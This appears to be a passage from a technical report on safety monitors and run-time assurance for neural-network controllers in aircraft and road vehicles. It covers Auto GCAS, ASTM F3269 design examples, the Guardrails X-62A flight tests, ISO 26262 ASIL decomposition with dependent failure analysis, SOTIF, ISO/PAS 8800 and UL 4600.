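The Air Force's order of priorities was acceptable because the unassured function, the pilot, was already good. Trained pilots avoid the ground on nearly every flight without Auto GCAS, so a missed recovery leaves the aircraft as safe as it would be without the system. An automatic pull-up in the middle of an attack run, however, would create a new danger and give pilots a reason to override the system. The same order would be hard to defend for a neural network with no comparable record.

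Engineers call an unwanted intervention a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), a design study, reports a consensus that an intervention is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". The two qualities are linked because a harder pull-up uses less height and can start later. A later start makes it less likely that the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

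A little mechanics shows how late it can be. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a simplified model of an aircraft flying with its wings level. If the speed *V* stays constant and the aircraft immediately reaches a pull of *N* times gravity *g*, integrating their equations gives the height lost in pulling out of a dive at angle γ:

ΔH = (V²/g) ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)]

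At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 450 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. If it first needs one second to roll level, it loses another 177 metres. The recovery must therefore start about 630 metres above flat ground, when the aircraft is about 3.5 seconds from impact. These figures are illustrative, not the F-16's settings, and a real system also needs a margin for errors in the map and the measured position.

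The formula also shows why starting the recovery late doesn't prevent every nuisance activation. A pilot pulling 9 g from the same dive, with the wings already level, would need only about 230 metres. That pilot could safely wait more than a second longer than a system that pulls 5 g, so the autopilot might take over during a dive that was under control. Margins for error widen this gap because they make the automatic recovery start earlier.

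This is most difficult in attack runs, because the pilot is diving at the ground on purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system's first save came when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

### The service record

Flight testing of Auto GCAS began in 2009 on an F-16D at what is now NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, and the Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 Block 40 and 50 jets in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the squadron that tested the system before its introduction was still testing fixes for issues found in the field when it had saved four pilots.

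Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and an earlier AFRL notice gives 11 and 10. The figures probably differ because they date from different times.

The F-22 fighter also carries Auto GCAS. According to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022), the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* dates the save Lockheed Martin considers definite to June 2020.

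Calling an activation a save means claiming that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The claim is fairly strong because the system acts at the last moment, when few pilots could still recover. But the pilot may also contribute to the recovery. Popular Science describes two cases over the Nevada ranges in which the system took over from unconscious pilots, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

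Lockheed Martin's tally counts only successes. It omits needless activations and equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. If such accidents cause 75 per cent of all F-16 deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of the total, but the 98 per cent figure is an estimate, not a measured result.

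A crash off Taiwan in January 2026 points to one kind of loss that Auto GCAS might not prevent. The F-16V that disappeared did not yet have the system, and politicians pressed the air force to install it faster. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, who warned against blaming the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. In May the air force said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, although the manufacturer was still decoding the flight data recorder, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). If it did, the same failure could also have disabled Auto GCAS had the system been installed.

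Taiwan's retrofit also shows that the recovery function depends on the aircraft's flight controls. Auto GCAS needs digital controls to fly the manoeuvre, but Taiwan's older F-16s had analogue ones, so engineers first had to develop a partly digital flight control computer. The air force expects the whole fleet to have Auto GCAS by the end of 2028. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports the US Navy's plans to adopt it, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

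### Why the problem suited the method

Auto GCAS deals with one hazard, and accident records had already shown the losses it caused. According to Air Combat Command, the analysis that helped win approval estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft. The terrain barely changes, so engineers can map it in advance and check the map without time pressure. Pulling up nearly always works, because there is usually nothing above the aircraft to hit.

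The recovery also takes only a few seconds. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer, so a monitor that had to predict a two-minute return to an airfield would need wider margins and intervene more often. Pilots also seldom need rescuing. The system has made about a dozen saves over several years on a fleet of more than 600 F-16s.

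### Three other designs in F3269

Nagarajan and colleagues describe three more of the standard's examples, which differ mainly in what happens once the monitor rejects the unassured function.

Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed a machine-learning autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning as it flies. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the safety monitor switches to a recovery function. If that isn't enough, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. The monitor checks the autopilot's behaviour rather than its weights, so the weights don't need to stay fixed. But because the autopilot changes continuously, there is no distinct new version for engineers to recheck, and the false alarm rate they measured before certification could drift as it learns.

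The human pilot is the final safeguard in this design but the unassured function in Auto GCAS. Both roles make sense if the designer is clear about which human failures matter. A pilot who is awake and looking out can catch a misbehaving autopilot, but a disoriented pilot cannot, so the aircraft then depends on the automatic recovery alone.

Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy contributed the second example, a simplified version of an architecture that he says has flown an experimental aircraft over two decades. A conventional controller relies on an imperfect mathematical model of the aircraft, and a neural network learns the model's errors and corrects for them. A human safety pilot takes over if the aircraft behaves badly, so one person is both the monitor and the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the prevailing arrangement in flight tests of autonomous vehicles. It depends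 on the pilot seeing the problem in time. ASTM's appendix on this example treats flights within the pilot's sight separately from flights beyond it, where something other than the pilot's eyes has to notice the problem.

The third example, from Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is a cargo drone from a feasibility study called Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery. A small aircraft over empty land puts few people at risk, so the designers use a geofence to keep the drone there. The monitor needs only the drone's position to detect a violation. If the drone violates the fence, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

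To comply with F3269, DLR's design must use the fence that ends the flight as the trigger threshold. The predefined bound lies further out, at or before the edge of the populated area. A false alarm has far worse consequences here than in an F-16, because a terminated cargo flight does not resume, whereas a fighter pilot gets control back within seconds. The designers accept this in exchange for a simple recovery that does not depend on the flight software working.

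### When monitors want different recoveries

Each of these designs guards against one main danger or has a clear order of backups. An uncrewed aircraft that has to avoid the ground, other traffic and the edge of its permitted area needs several monitors, which may command incompatible manoeuvres. NASA's Armstrong centre developed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture while working on this problem in its Traveler project. Nagarajan and colleagues report that in 2020 Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed an initial scheme for the architecture that resolves conflicts between monitors according to risk.

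Choosing by risk can give a different result from ranking hazards in a fixed order. Suppose a drone is flying towards an empty hillside with a helicopter above it. The ground monitor recommends climbing, which carries a 2 per cent chance of hitting the helicopter, which has four people aboard. The traffic monitor recommends descending, which carries a 50 per cent chance of hitting the hill. A fixed rule that always puts the ground first would choose the climb, with an expected 0.08 deaths if a collision kills everyone aboard. A rule based on risk to people would choose the descent, which endangers only the drone. The fixed rule is much easier to verify, because a risk-based arbitrator needs estimates of both probabilities and some idea of who is nearby, all assured to the same level as the rest of the monitor.

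The Air Force faces a similar conflict when it combines Auto GCAS with its automatic air collision avoidance system, because a pull-up could take a fighter into the path of another aircraft.

Singletary and colleagues avoided the conflict by using one manoeuvre to avoid several dangers. The backup in their system, Guardrails, is a level 180-degree turn. Turning back keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, and holding its height keeps it between a floor and a ceiling. The software tracks a single margin, the smallest of the margins to the individual limits, so it needs no arbitration. This works only for dangers that a level turn can avoid, and an aircraft already diving steeply at the ground needs to pull up first.

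### Flight tests on the X-62A

In September 2024 the Guardrails team tested the system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new control software. An AI can fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests therefore give evidence of how well the monitor and recovery work, but little evidence of how often a learned controller would trigger them.

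Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to backup. It simulates the turn from the aircraft's current state, finds the smallest margin *h* to any limit along the way, and also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state the aircraft can safely hold. It then mixes the two commands, giving the backup a share

λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a tuning constant. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. When βh is 1, the backup has 37 per cent of the command, and at zero margin it has all of it.

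The team flew 14 test points over five flights and reports that all succeeded. In one, the pilot tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet in turn, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot asked for far more than the 4 g limit. For this limit Guardrails capped the command, but the aircraft responds with a slight lag, and the measured load exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g. That would have been a failure if 4 g had been a predefined bound under F3269, so a designer would have to cap the command somewhat lower. The tests are weaker evidence for protection near real terrain, because the floor was an imaginary one high above the desert and the model behind the turn treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

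In simulation, a neural network has flown an aircraft under this kind of protection. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a network to hold height, heading and speed in a detailed simulation of the X-62A, and set the aircraft on course towards another. The run-time assurance system, designed on a simpler model, carried out the evasive manoeuvre. The researchers had to tune the system's parameters to keep the simulated aircraft within its constraints, so the mathematical guarantee did not carry over automatically to the detailed model.

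Guardrails also raises a compliance question, because F3269 requires the command to come from exactly one function and a blend of two commands does not. A designer could perhaps call the blending calculation a recovery function that takes the pilot's or the network's command as one of its checked inputs. That function would then have to be selected whenever λ is above zero, and with this formula λ never quite reaches zero.

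## ISO 26262: splitting a safety requirement between a function and its monitor

F3269 mostly leaves the designer to decide how rigorously to develop the monitor and how far to separate it from the function it watches. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has explicit rules on both. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in 2011 with conventional hardware and software in mind, not neural networks. But a rule in Part 9 lets engineers develop a function under ordinary quality management, provided that a monitor developed to the highest level can prevent the harm by itself.

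### How a hazard gets its level

Suppose a neural network controls a delivery van's automatic emergency braking using camera images. One hazard is that the van brakes at full force on a motorway with nothing in its way, and the vehicle behind hits it. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate such a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure to the situation from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 (easily avoided) to C3 (few people can avoid it).

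A table in Part 3 turns the three grades into a level. If none of the grades is zero, engineers can get the same result by adding the numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Only S3, E4 and C3 together produce ASIL D. One team might give unwanted full braking those grades, while another might argue that many following drivers would brake in time, which would reduce the controllability grade to C2 and the level to ASIL C.

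The engineers then write a safety goal, here to prevent unwanted hard braking, and give it the hazard's level. From the goal they derive system requirements, and from those, requirements for individual hardware and software components. Each derived requirement inherits the goal's level, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). Without a further rule, the ASIL D requirement would fall on the neural network, and its developers would have to apply the most demanding set of software methods in Part 6.

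### The permitted splits

The further rule is ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assign them to sufficiently independent elements, and may then develop those elements to lower levels. ISO permits these combinations:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
| --- | --- |
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
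| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |

The letter in brackets is the level of the original safety goal. Developers apply the ASIL B methods to a B(D) element, but the label shows that an ASIL D goal depends on it. Engineers may choose higher levels than those in the table and may split a requirement more than once.

The D(D) + QM(D) split suits a learned function best. The van's engineers could give the ASIL D part to a simple limiter on the brakes and the QM part to the network. ISO explains in a note on this split that a quality management system can be enough to develop the QM element. The network's developers would then not have to apply the ASIL methods of Part 6, many of which do not fit a neural network. The other two ASIL D splits help less because they leave the network with at least ASIL A.

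ISO recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, its term for the part that detects or controls a failure, because such parts are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect. Simplex uses the same reasoning, and the F3269 working group's rule for monitors gives the same result.

Unlike F3269, ISO 26262 requires engineers who split a requirement between a function and its safety mechanism to give the function a safety requirement too. The van's network would therefore have a written requirement not to brake excessively, which its developers would work to meet through ordinary quality management.

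### Why the letters add up

Engineers often remember the permitted splits with a sum. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in every permitted split add up to the original level. Splitting ASIL D into C(D) and A(D), and then the C(D) into B(D) and A(D), gives three levels that still add up to 4. Further splits could spread an ASIL D requirement over four ASIL A(D) elements, but each would have to meet the whole requirement alone and be independent of the others.

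The sum has no probabilistic meaning. For software, an ASIL is a set of development methods, such as coding guidelines, static analysis (checking code without running it) and fault injection. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues note in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (2025) that ISO 26262 does not set failure rate targets for software, so an engineer has no rates to multiply to show that two ASIL B programs are as reliable as one at ASIL D.

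Hardware has numerical targets, and decomposition does not change them. For an ASIL D goal, Part 5 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. If the van's engineers choose B(D) + B(D), the hardware must still meet that target. Suppose each channel fails once in 10 million hours. If the failures were fully independent, both channels would fail in the same hour once in 100 trillion hours, a million times less often than the target allows. ISO does not let engineers assume that independence, so they have to calculate the rate for the combined system, including anything the channels share.

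HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), an engineering consultancy's presentation, warns that people in the industry use "ASIL" too readily without its context, and that some treat the standard as a box-ticking exercise. The addition rule makes both habits easier, because a designer can use it to check a split without asking whether the conditions for the split hold.

### Conditions on a split

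The most demanding condition is that each new requirement must satisfy the original requirement by itself. Dividing a job into steps does not meet this condition. If one component detects an obstacle and another applies the brakes, neither can prevent a collision alone, so both inherit the full ASIL. Engineers must also consider each original requirement individually. The van must avoid unwanted braking and brake for pedestrians, and a split that works for one of these requirements may not work for the other.

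The elements must be sufficiently independent. If they are not, each returns to the original level, so the van's network would again need to meet ASIL D. When both elements are software, ISO requires engineers to check their independence at the system level, because two separate programs may run on the same processor.

Running two copies of the same software generally does not justify a lower integrity level. Two identical networks on two chips protect the van when one chip breaks, but if the network mistakes a shadow for a lorry, both copies make the same mistake. The majority-voting controllers that Sha and colleagues criticised had the same weakness. ISO 26262 allows an exception if an analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent or that any shared cause of failure would lead to a safe state.

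The safety requirement on the part that selects between channels generally cannot be split either. If a switch decides whether the brakes follow the network or the limiter, a fault in the switch can defeat both, so the switch must meet the full ASIL D.

Part 9's warnings about duplicated software and switches are notes, which are guidance. The binding requirement is sufficient independence. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its duplicated software deserves a lower level, but it would need evidence.

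If a system cannot be made safe by switching it off, ISO 26262 also requires engineers to show that the independent elements are available often enough. Switching off the van's automatic braking prevents unwanted braking, and the driver can still use the brake pedal. In a driverless vehicle, switching off a faulty steering function at speed would be dangerous. Blocking the network's steering commands would not be enough, because the vehicle would still need something to steer it. F3269 always requires such a recovery function, whereas in ISO 26262 the need for one follows from the availability requirement.

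### A limiter that can do the job alone

The unwanted braking requirement suits the D(D) + QM(D) split well. Suppose the van is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the van brakes at full force, it stops in about 56 metres. The car needs the same braking distance plus the 45 metres it covers before its driver reacts. The 30-metre gap is 15 metres too short, so the car hits the van.

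The engineers therefore place a limiter between the network and the brakes. It caps the brake pressure at the value that slows the van at 3 m/s² and cuts off the request after two seconds, so the van can lose at most 6 metres per second in one intervention. If the driver behind does nothing for those two seconds, the gap shrinks by 6 metres to 24. The car then closes it at 6 metres per second, which gives the driver another four seconds to slow down.

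The limiter satisfies the safety requirement whatever the network does. It needs a stored limit, a timer and a way to restrict the pressure, so developers can specify it fully and test it at ASIL D.

The limiter also weakens the emergency braking. Against a real obstacle, slowing from 30 metres per second to 24 removes 36 per cent of the van's kinetic energy, which helps but will often not prevent a collision. The designer could let the network brake harder when something confirms that an obstacle is there. But if the limiter relies on that confirmation to lift its cap, whatever provides it becomes part of the ASIL D monitor. The monitor would then not be as easy to assure, because it would have to detect what is on the road.

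### Looking for shared causes

The engineers next have to show that the network and the limiter are independent. ISO 26262 calls this work dependent failure analysis. Two failures are dependent if the probability that both happen is not simply the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B)

exida, a company that certifies safety-related products, explains that ISO recognises two kinds: common-cause failures, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Freedom from interference excludes only cascading failures that would violate a safety goal, while independence excludes both kinds. Two elements can be free from interference and still lose power together.

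Shared causes can produce far more dangerous failures than independent faults that happen to coincide. Suppose the network commands excessive braking in one hour out of 1,000, and the limiter is not working in one hour out of a million. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one hour out of a billion. Suppose also that a power fault affecting both occurs in one hour out of 10 million. That fault alone causes 100 times as many dangerous hours as the coincidence of separate failures, so improving the limiter's software would hardly change the result.

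If the van's network and limiter ran on different cores of the same chip, the engineers would review everything the two share.

| What they share | How it could defeat both | A possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts the network's output and the limiter's stored cap | A separate supply for the limiter, and a voltage detector that shuts off automatic braking |
| Clock | A slow clock makes the network overestimate closing speeds and brake, while the limiter's two seconds last longer | A separate clock to check the first |
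| Memory | The network's program writes outside its own area and overwrites the cap | Hardware memory protection, or a separate chip |
| Sensors | A false image makes the network brake and also persuades the limiter to lift its cap | A cap that never depends on the camera |
| Tools | A compiler bug corrupts the arithmetic in both programs | Different compilers, or checks of the compiled code |
| Assumptions | Both teams assume that the van is fully loaded | A shared list of assumptions that a third team tests |

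The clock example assumes that the camera takes pictures at its own rate and the chip measures the time between them. If the chip's clock runs at half speed, it counts half the true interval, so an obstacle seems to approach twice as fast and the network brakes for a vehicle that poses no danger. The same fault weakens the limiter, whose timer uses that clock, so it allows four seconds of braking.

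The memory fault in the table is a cascading failure, because the network's error spreads to the limiter. Most of the other entries are common causes. The camera is a risk only because the designer chose to let the limiter use it, since the basic limiter needs no sensor.

Running the network and the limiter on separate chips, with separate clocks and power supplies, does not remove a mistaken assumption that both teams share. Suppose both teams calibrated the brakes on a van with a mass of 3,500 kilograms. When the van is unloaded and weighs 2,000 kilograms, the same brake force slows it more sharply, so the limiter's cap allows 5.25 m/s² where the engineers expected 3. Engineers can find this mistake only by comparing the two teams' assumptions or by testing an empty van.

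### The 2018 edition and the one to come

ISO replaced the 2011 edition in December 2018. The second edition's foreword, printed in BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British edition, lists the main changes, which include more guidance on dependent failure analysis but not the splitting rules. Part 9 of the second edition has one annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures and another with example architectures for decomposition. The standard's scope also grew from passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms to all road vehicles except mopeds. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019), published a few months later, describes the principle as it stood in 2011, with redundant requirements on sufficiently independent elements that each achieve the safety goal alone.

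ISO is working on a third edition. Work on Part 3 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3's title has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Part 9 was still a working draft in March 2026, when ISO closed a comment period on it, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. HORIBA MIRA expected publication around the last quarter of 2027 but said the date could change.

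Changes in car design explain some of the need for a revision. HORIBA MIRA points out that ISO conceived the standard for separate systems such as braking and steering, whereas manufacturers now combine many functions on a few central computers. That makes independence harder to show, because a braking function with its own controller and power supply is separate almost by default, but on a central computer engineers have to build the separation and prove it.

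### Why a pedestrian detector gains little from a split

The same van must also detect a pedestrian in its path and brake. Suppose this requirement is ASIL D too, and the engineers try D(D) + QM(D) again, with the network in the QM role. The ASIL D element must satisfy the original requirement alone, so it has to detect pedestrians without the network. If the engineers knew how to build such a detector and assure it at ASIL D, they would not need the network for safety. If they do not know how, they have no element for the ASIL D role and cannot use the split.

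The other splits are no easier. With B(D) + B(D), each of two detectors would have to find pedestrians on its own, and the developers would have to bring both to ASIL B. If both were neural networks, the developers would have to assure a learned function twice, and would also need measurements of how often the two miss the same person.

Salay and colleagues trace the difficulty to the requirement itself, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. People learn such categories partly from examples, which is why developers turn to machine learning. Engineers can still write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than 9 feet tall, so a check could reject taller detections. That check can remove false detections, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network has missed.

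Engineers can change the ASIL D element's job to stopping the van before it hits any solid object, which does not require recognising people. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can check whether anything occupies the space ahead, a task engineers can specify geometrically. At 50 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the van needs about 16 metres to stop, so the lidar check protects anyone already in the van's path at that distance.

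The monitor does not protect a person who steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead. To stop in that distance, the van would have to be travelling at no more than about 38 km/h when the person stepped out. A careful driver slows down on seeing a child near the road, but the van can do so only if the network recognises the child and predicts what the child might do. The monitor has taken over part of the original requirement, and the rest still depends on the learned function. Designers of autonomous vehicles face the same limit in the doer/checker arrangement, where a trusted component can veto another's proposed actions.

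### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not their nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when they work as intended. This also complicates the pedestrian case. A chip failure that turns the network's output to noise is a malfunction. If the chip computes correctly but the network misses a pedestrian against low sun, it is less clear that anything has malfunctioned, because the network did what its training led it to do.

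In 2017, Salay and colleagues classed mistakes in the training data or the learning algorithm as faults that raise a component's error rate, and concluded that ISO 26262's existing failure analysis applied to them. Scholz and colleagues, writing after newer standards had appeared, say that ISO 26262 does not address failures caused by inadequate data. This matters for decomposition because, under ISO 26262, a team can assign an ASIL to the resulting hazard and split it only if inadequate training counts as a fault rather than a performance limit.

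ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the performance side under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Scholz and colleagues describe how engineers use it to look for triggering conditions, the situations that expose a weakness in a system that has no fault. Low sun would be one for the van's camera. The engineers then test the system across scenarios against acceptance criteria, which ISO 21448 uses in place of ISO 26262's ASILs. ISO 21448 therefore has no counterpart to the addition rule, and an engineer who wants credit for a monitor has to show how it improves the system's performance, for instance that the lidar check leads to fewer collisions in low sun.

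Performance limits can also affect a function and its monitor together. Heavy fog weakens the camera image and scatters the lidar's laser light, so the network and the lidar check may both fail to detect a person even though every component works properly. A dependent failure analysis that covers only faults would miss this shared cause. Sari and Reuss propose ways to extend the analysis to such limits in automated driving, from the sensors to the decision-making software.

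ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the learned component itself. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Scholz and colleagues say it covers how developers choose and check training data, verify the trained model, decide which safety measures they need in operation, and build the overall safety argument. Under it, developers also consider properties such as robustness and resilience, because a gap in the training data may reduce robustness and then cause a wrong output on the road. The contents list of the 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems, so the specification adds to ISO 26262 without replacing it.

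Scholz and colleagues, at the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, apply all three documents to an electric motor. The motor's controller needs the position of the rotor, which manufacturers usually measure with a sensor. The team instead trained a neural network to estimate the position from the motor's currents and voltages, and ran the network on a microcontroller that meets ASIL D. ISO 26262 covers the microcontroller and the conventional software around the network. The chip's ASIL D rating does not show that the network's estimates are right, so the team uses ISO 21448 to look for operating conditions that could cause wrong estimates, and ISO/PAS 8800 for the network's training and testing.

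Removing the sensor from the motor saves money and space but makes monitoring harder, because a monitor could have compared the sensor's direct measurement with the network's estimate. Engineers could calculate the position with a conventional formula instead, but if it used the same current and voltage readings as the network, an error in those readings could make both results wrong. The team tested the method on a motor running at up to 6,000 revolutions per minute and does not claim that this represents a full automotive system.

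Scholz and colleagues also point out that a change to a model or a system's configuration must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions. This is stricter than F3269, which aims to allow upgrades with little change to the certification, but the reassessment should be short if the limiter does not depend on the network's behaviour.

### The software methods that do not fit

In 2017, Salay and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo assessed how well the 34 methods that Part 6 lists for individual software units fit machine learning. Some apply without change. For example, testers can still try boundary values and can inject faults by breaking connections in a network. About 40 per cent of the methods don't apply at all, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a trained network. Most of the highly recommended methods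 that do apply belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter less for safety.

A longer report followed, by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They blamed two obstacles. Perception tasks often have no complete specification, and people cannot read a neural network in the way they read code. To estimate the effect of each obstacle, they calculated a score for each ASIL *a*:

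S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *C(m)* is 1 if method *m* can still be used and 0 if not, and *R(m, a)* is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The score is the weighted share of methods that can still be used, averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
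| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Testing loses very little when people cannot see inside the software, as long as there is a specification to test against. A missing specification removes about half the methods of each kind. A neural network that detects pedestrians is opaque and lacks a specification, so it should score worse than either row shows. Each score is a count of methods weighted by ISO's degree of recommendation, a rough guide to how much each method contributes to safety.

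Giving the network the QM(D) role avoids all this, because its developers don't need the ASIL methods. This helps when a limiter can meet the safety requirement, as with unwanted braking, but not with pedestrians, where some element still has to meet the full requirement.

The 2017 paper recommended that ISO state the purpose of a method, so that developers could achieve it in other ways. The team also recommended that the standard discourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot divide such a network into stable parts to check separately. For high ASILs, the team doubted that more or better training data would ever reduce the error rate enough, and recommended fault tolerance. They proposed restricting the network to a "safety envelope" of actions already known to be safe, which is close to what the van's limiter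 does. They also proposed running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data and treating disagreement as a warning.

ISO has since answered part of the critique, mostly outside ISO 26262. None of the main changes listed for that standard's 2018 edition concerns machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the SOTIF standard, then in development, handled performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing but set no requirements for developing the software. ISO/PAS 8800 fills some of that gap with guidance on data, training and verification. In 2025, Scholz and colleagues still found that developers had little guidance on combining the three documents, which could lead to duplicated work and inconsistent safety processes.

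### Supervising AI with conventional functions

Outside the car industry, the closest document is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers AI in safety-related systems across industries and draws mainly on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262.

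ISO/IEC state that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. A conventional monitor can avoid this restriction because IEC 61508 distinguishes equipment and its control system from the safety functions that keep the equipment in a safe state. If a neural network controls a machine and a conventional safety function stops the machine when it exceeds its limits, the network is outside the safety function, so the prohibition on AI in safety functions does not apply to it.

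TR 5469's scope includes this case, which it describes as using non-AI safety functions to ensure the safety of AI-controlled equipment. Its chapter on control measures has separate parts on detection mechanisms for switching, a supervision function that keeps behaviour "within safe limits", and redundancy and diversity. However, the report mainly addresses AI that forms part of a safety function or that engineers use to design one. It is also informative, so engineers can draw on its advice but cannot claim compliance with it as they can with the requirements in ISO 26262.

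ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series of technical specifications. The proposal for its guidance part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, keeps supervision in scope and describes the supervising function as "based on conventional technology". A third part will give examples of application. Comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

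## UL 4600 and the doer/checker design in autonomous vehicles

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive with no human supervision. The developer writes a safety case for the whole vehicle, and an assessor checks it for gaps. The standard does not list the parts of a run-time assurance system, as F3269 does, or grade the rigour of each element, as ISO 26262 does. ISO 26262 also mandates a safety case, but *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that this case compiles what engineers produce during development. Under UL 4600, the argument itself is the main thing the developer has to produce.

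Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and announced it as its first standard for autonomous vehicles (UL, 2020). The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a principal contributor to the standard who keeps the unofficial page *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, expected in 2021 that a new edition would appear every year or two. However, the American National Standards Institute's store still lists the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous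 Products* (2023), as the most recent.

### What the developer has to argue

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics the developer has to consider. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The developer may leave out a topic that doesn't apply to the vehicle, but often has to justify the omission.

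UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the operational design domain, the conditions for which the vehicle is meant. Because unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, the safety case has to argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow. It must also give evidence that snow is so rare in that area that the risk from occasional stops is acceptable. UL requires an argument about what happens when conditions change, whereas F3269 only forbids use outside the coverage.

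The same scope text addresses machine learning by requiring the developer to consider the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data. It also covers misleading sensor readings, imprecise simulations, and defects in hardware, software, tools and supporting infrastructure. UL does not set the number of redundant channels. A developer who relies on redundancy has to argue that it works, and may use conformance with ISO 26262 as part of that argument, which brings in the analysis of shared causes described in the previous section.

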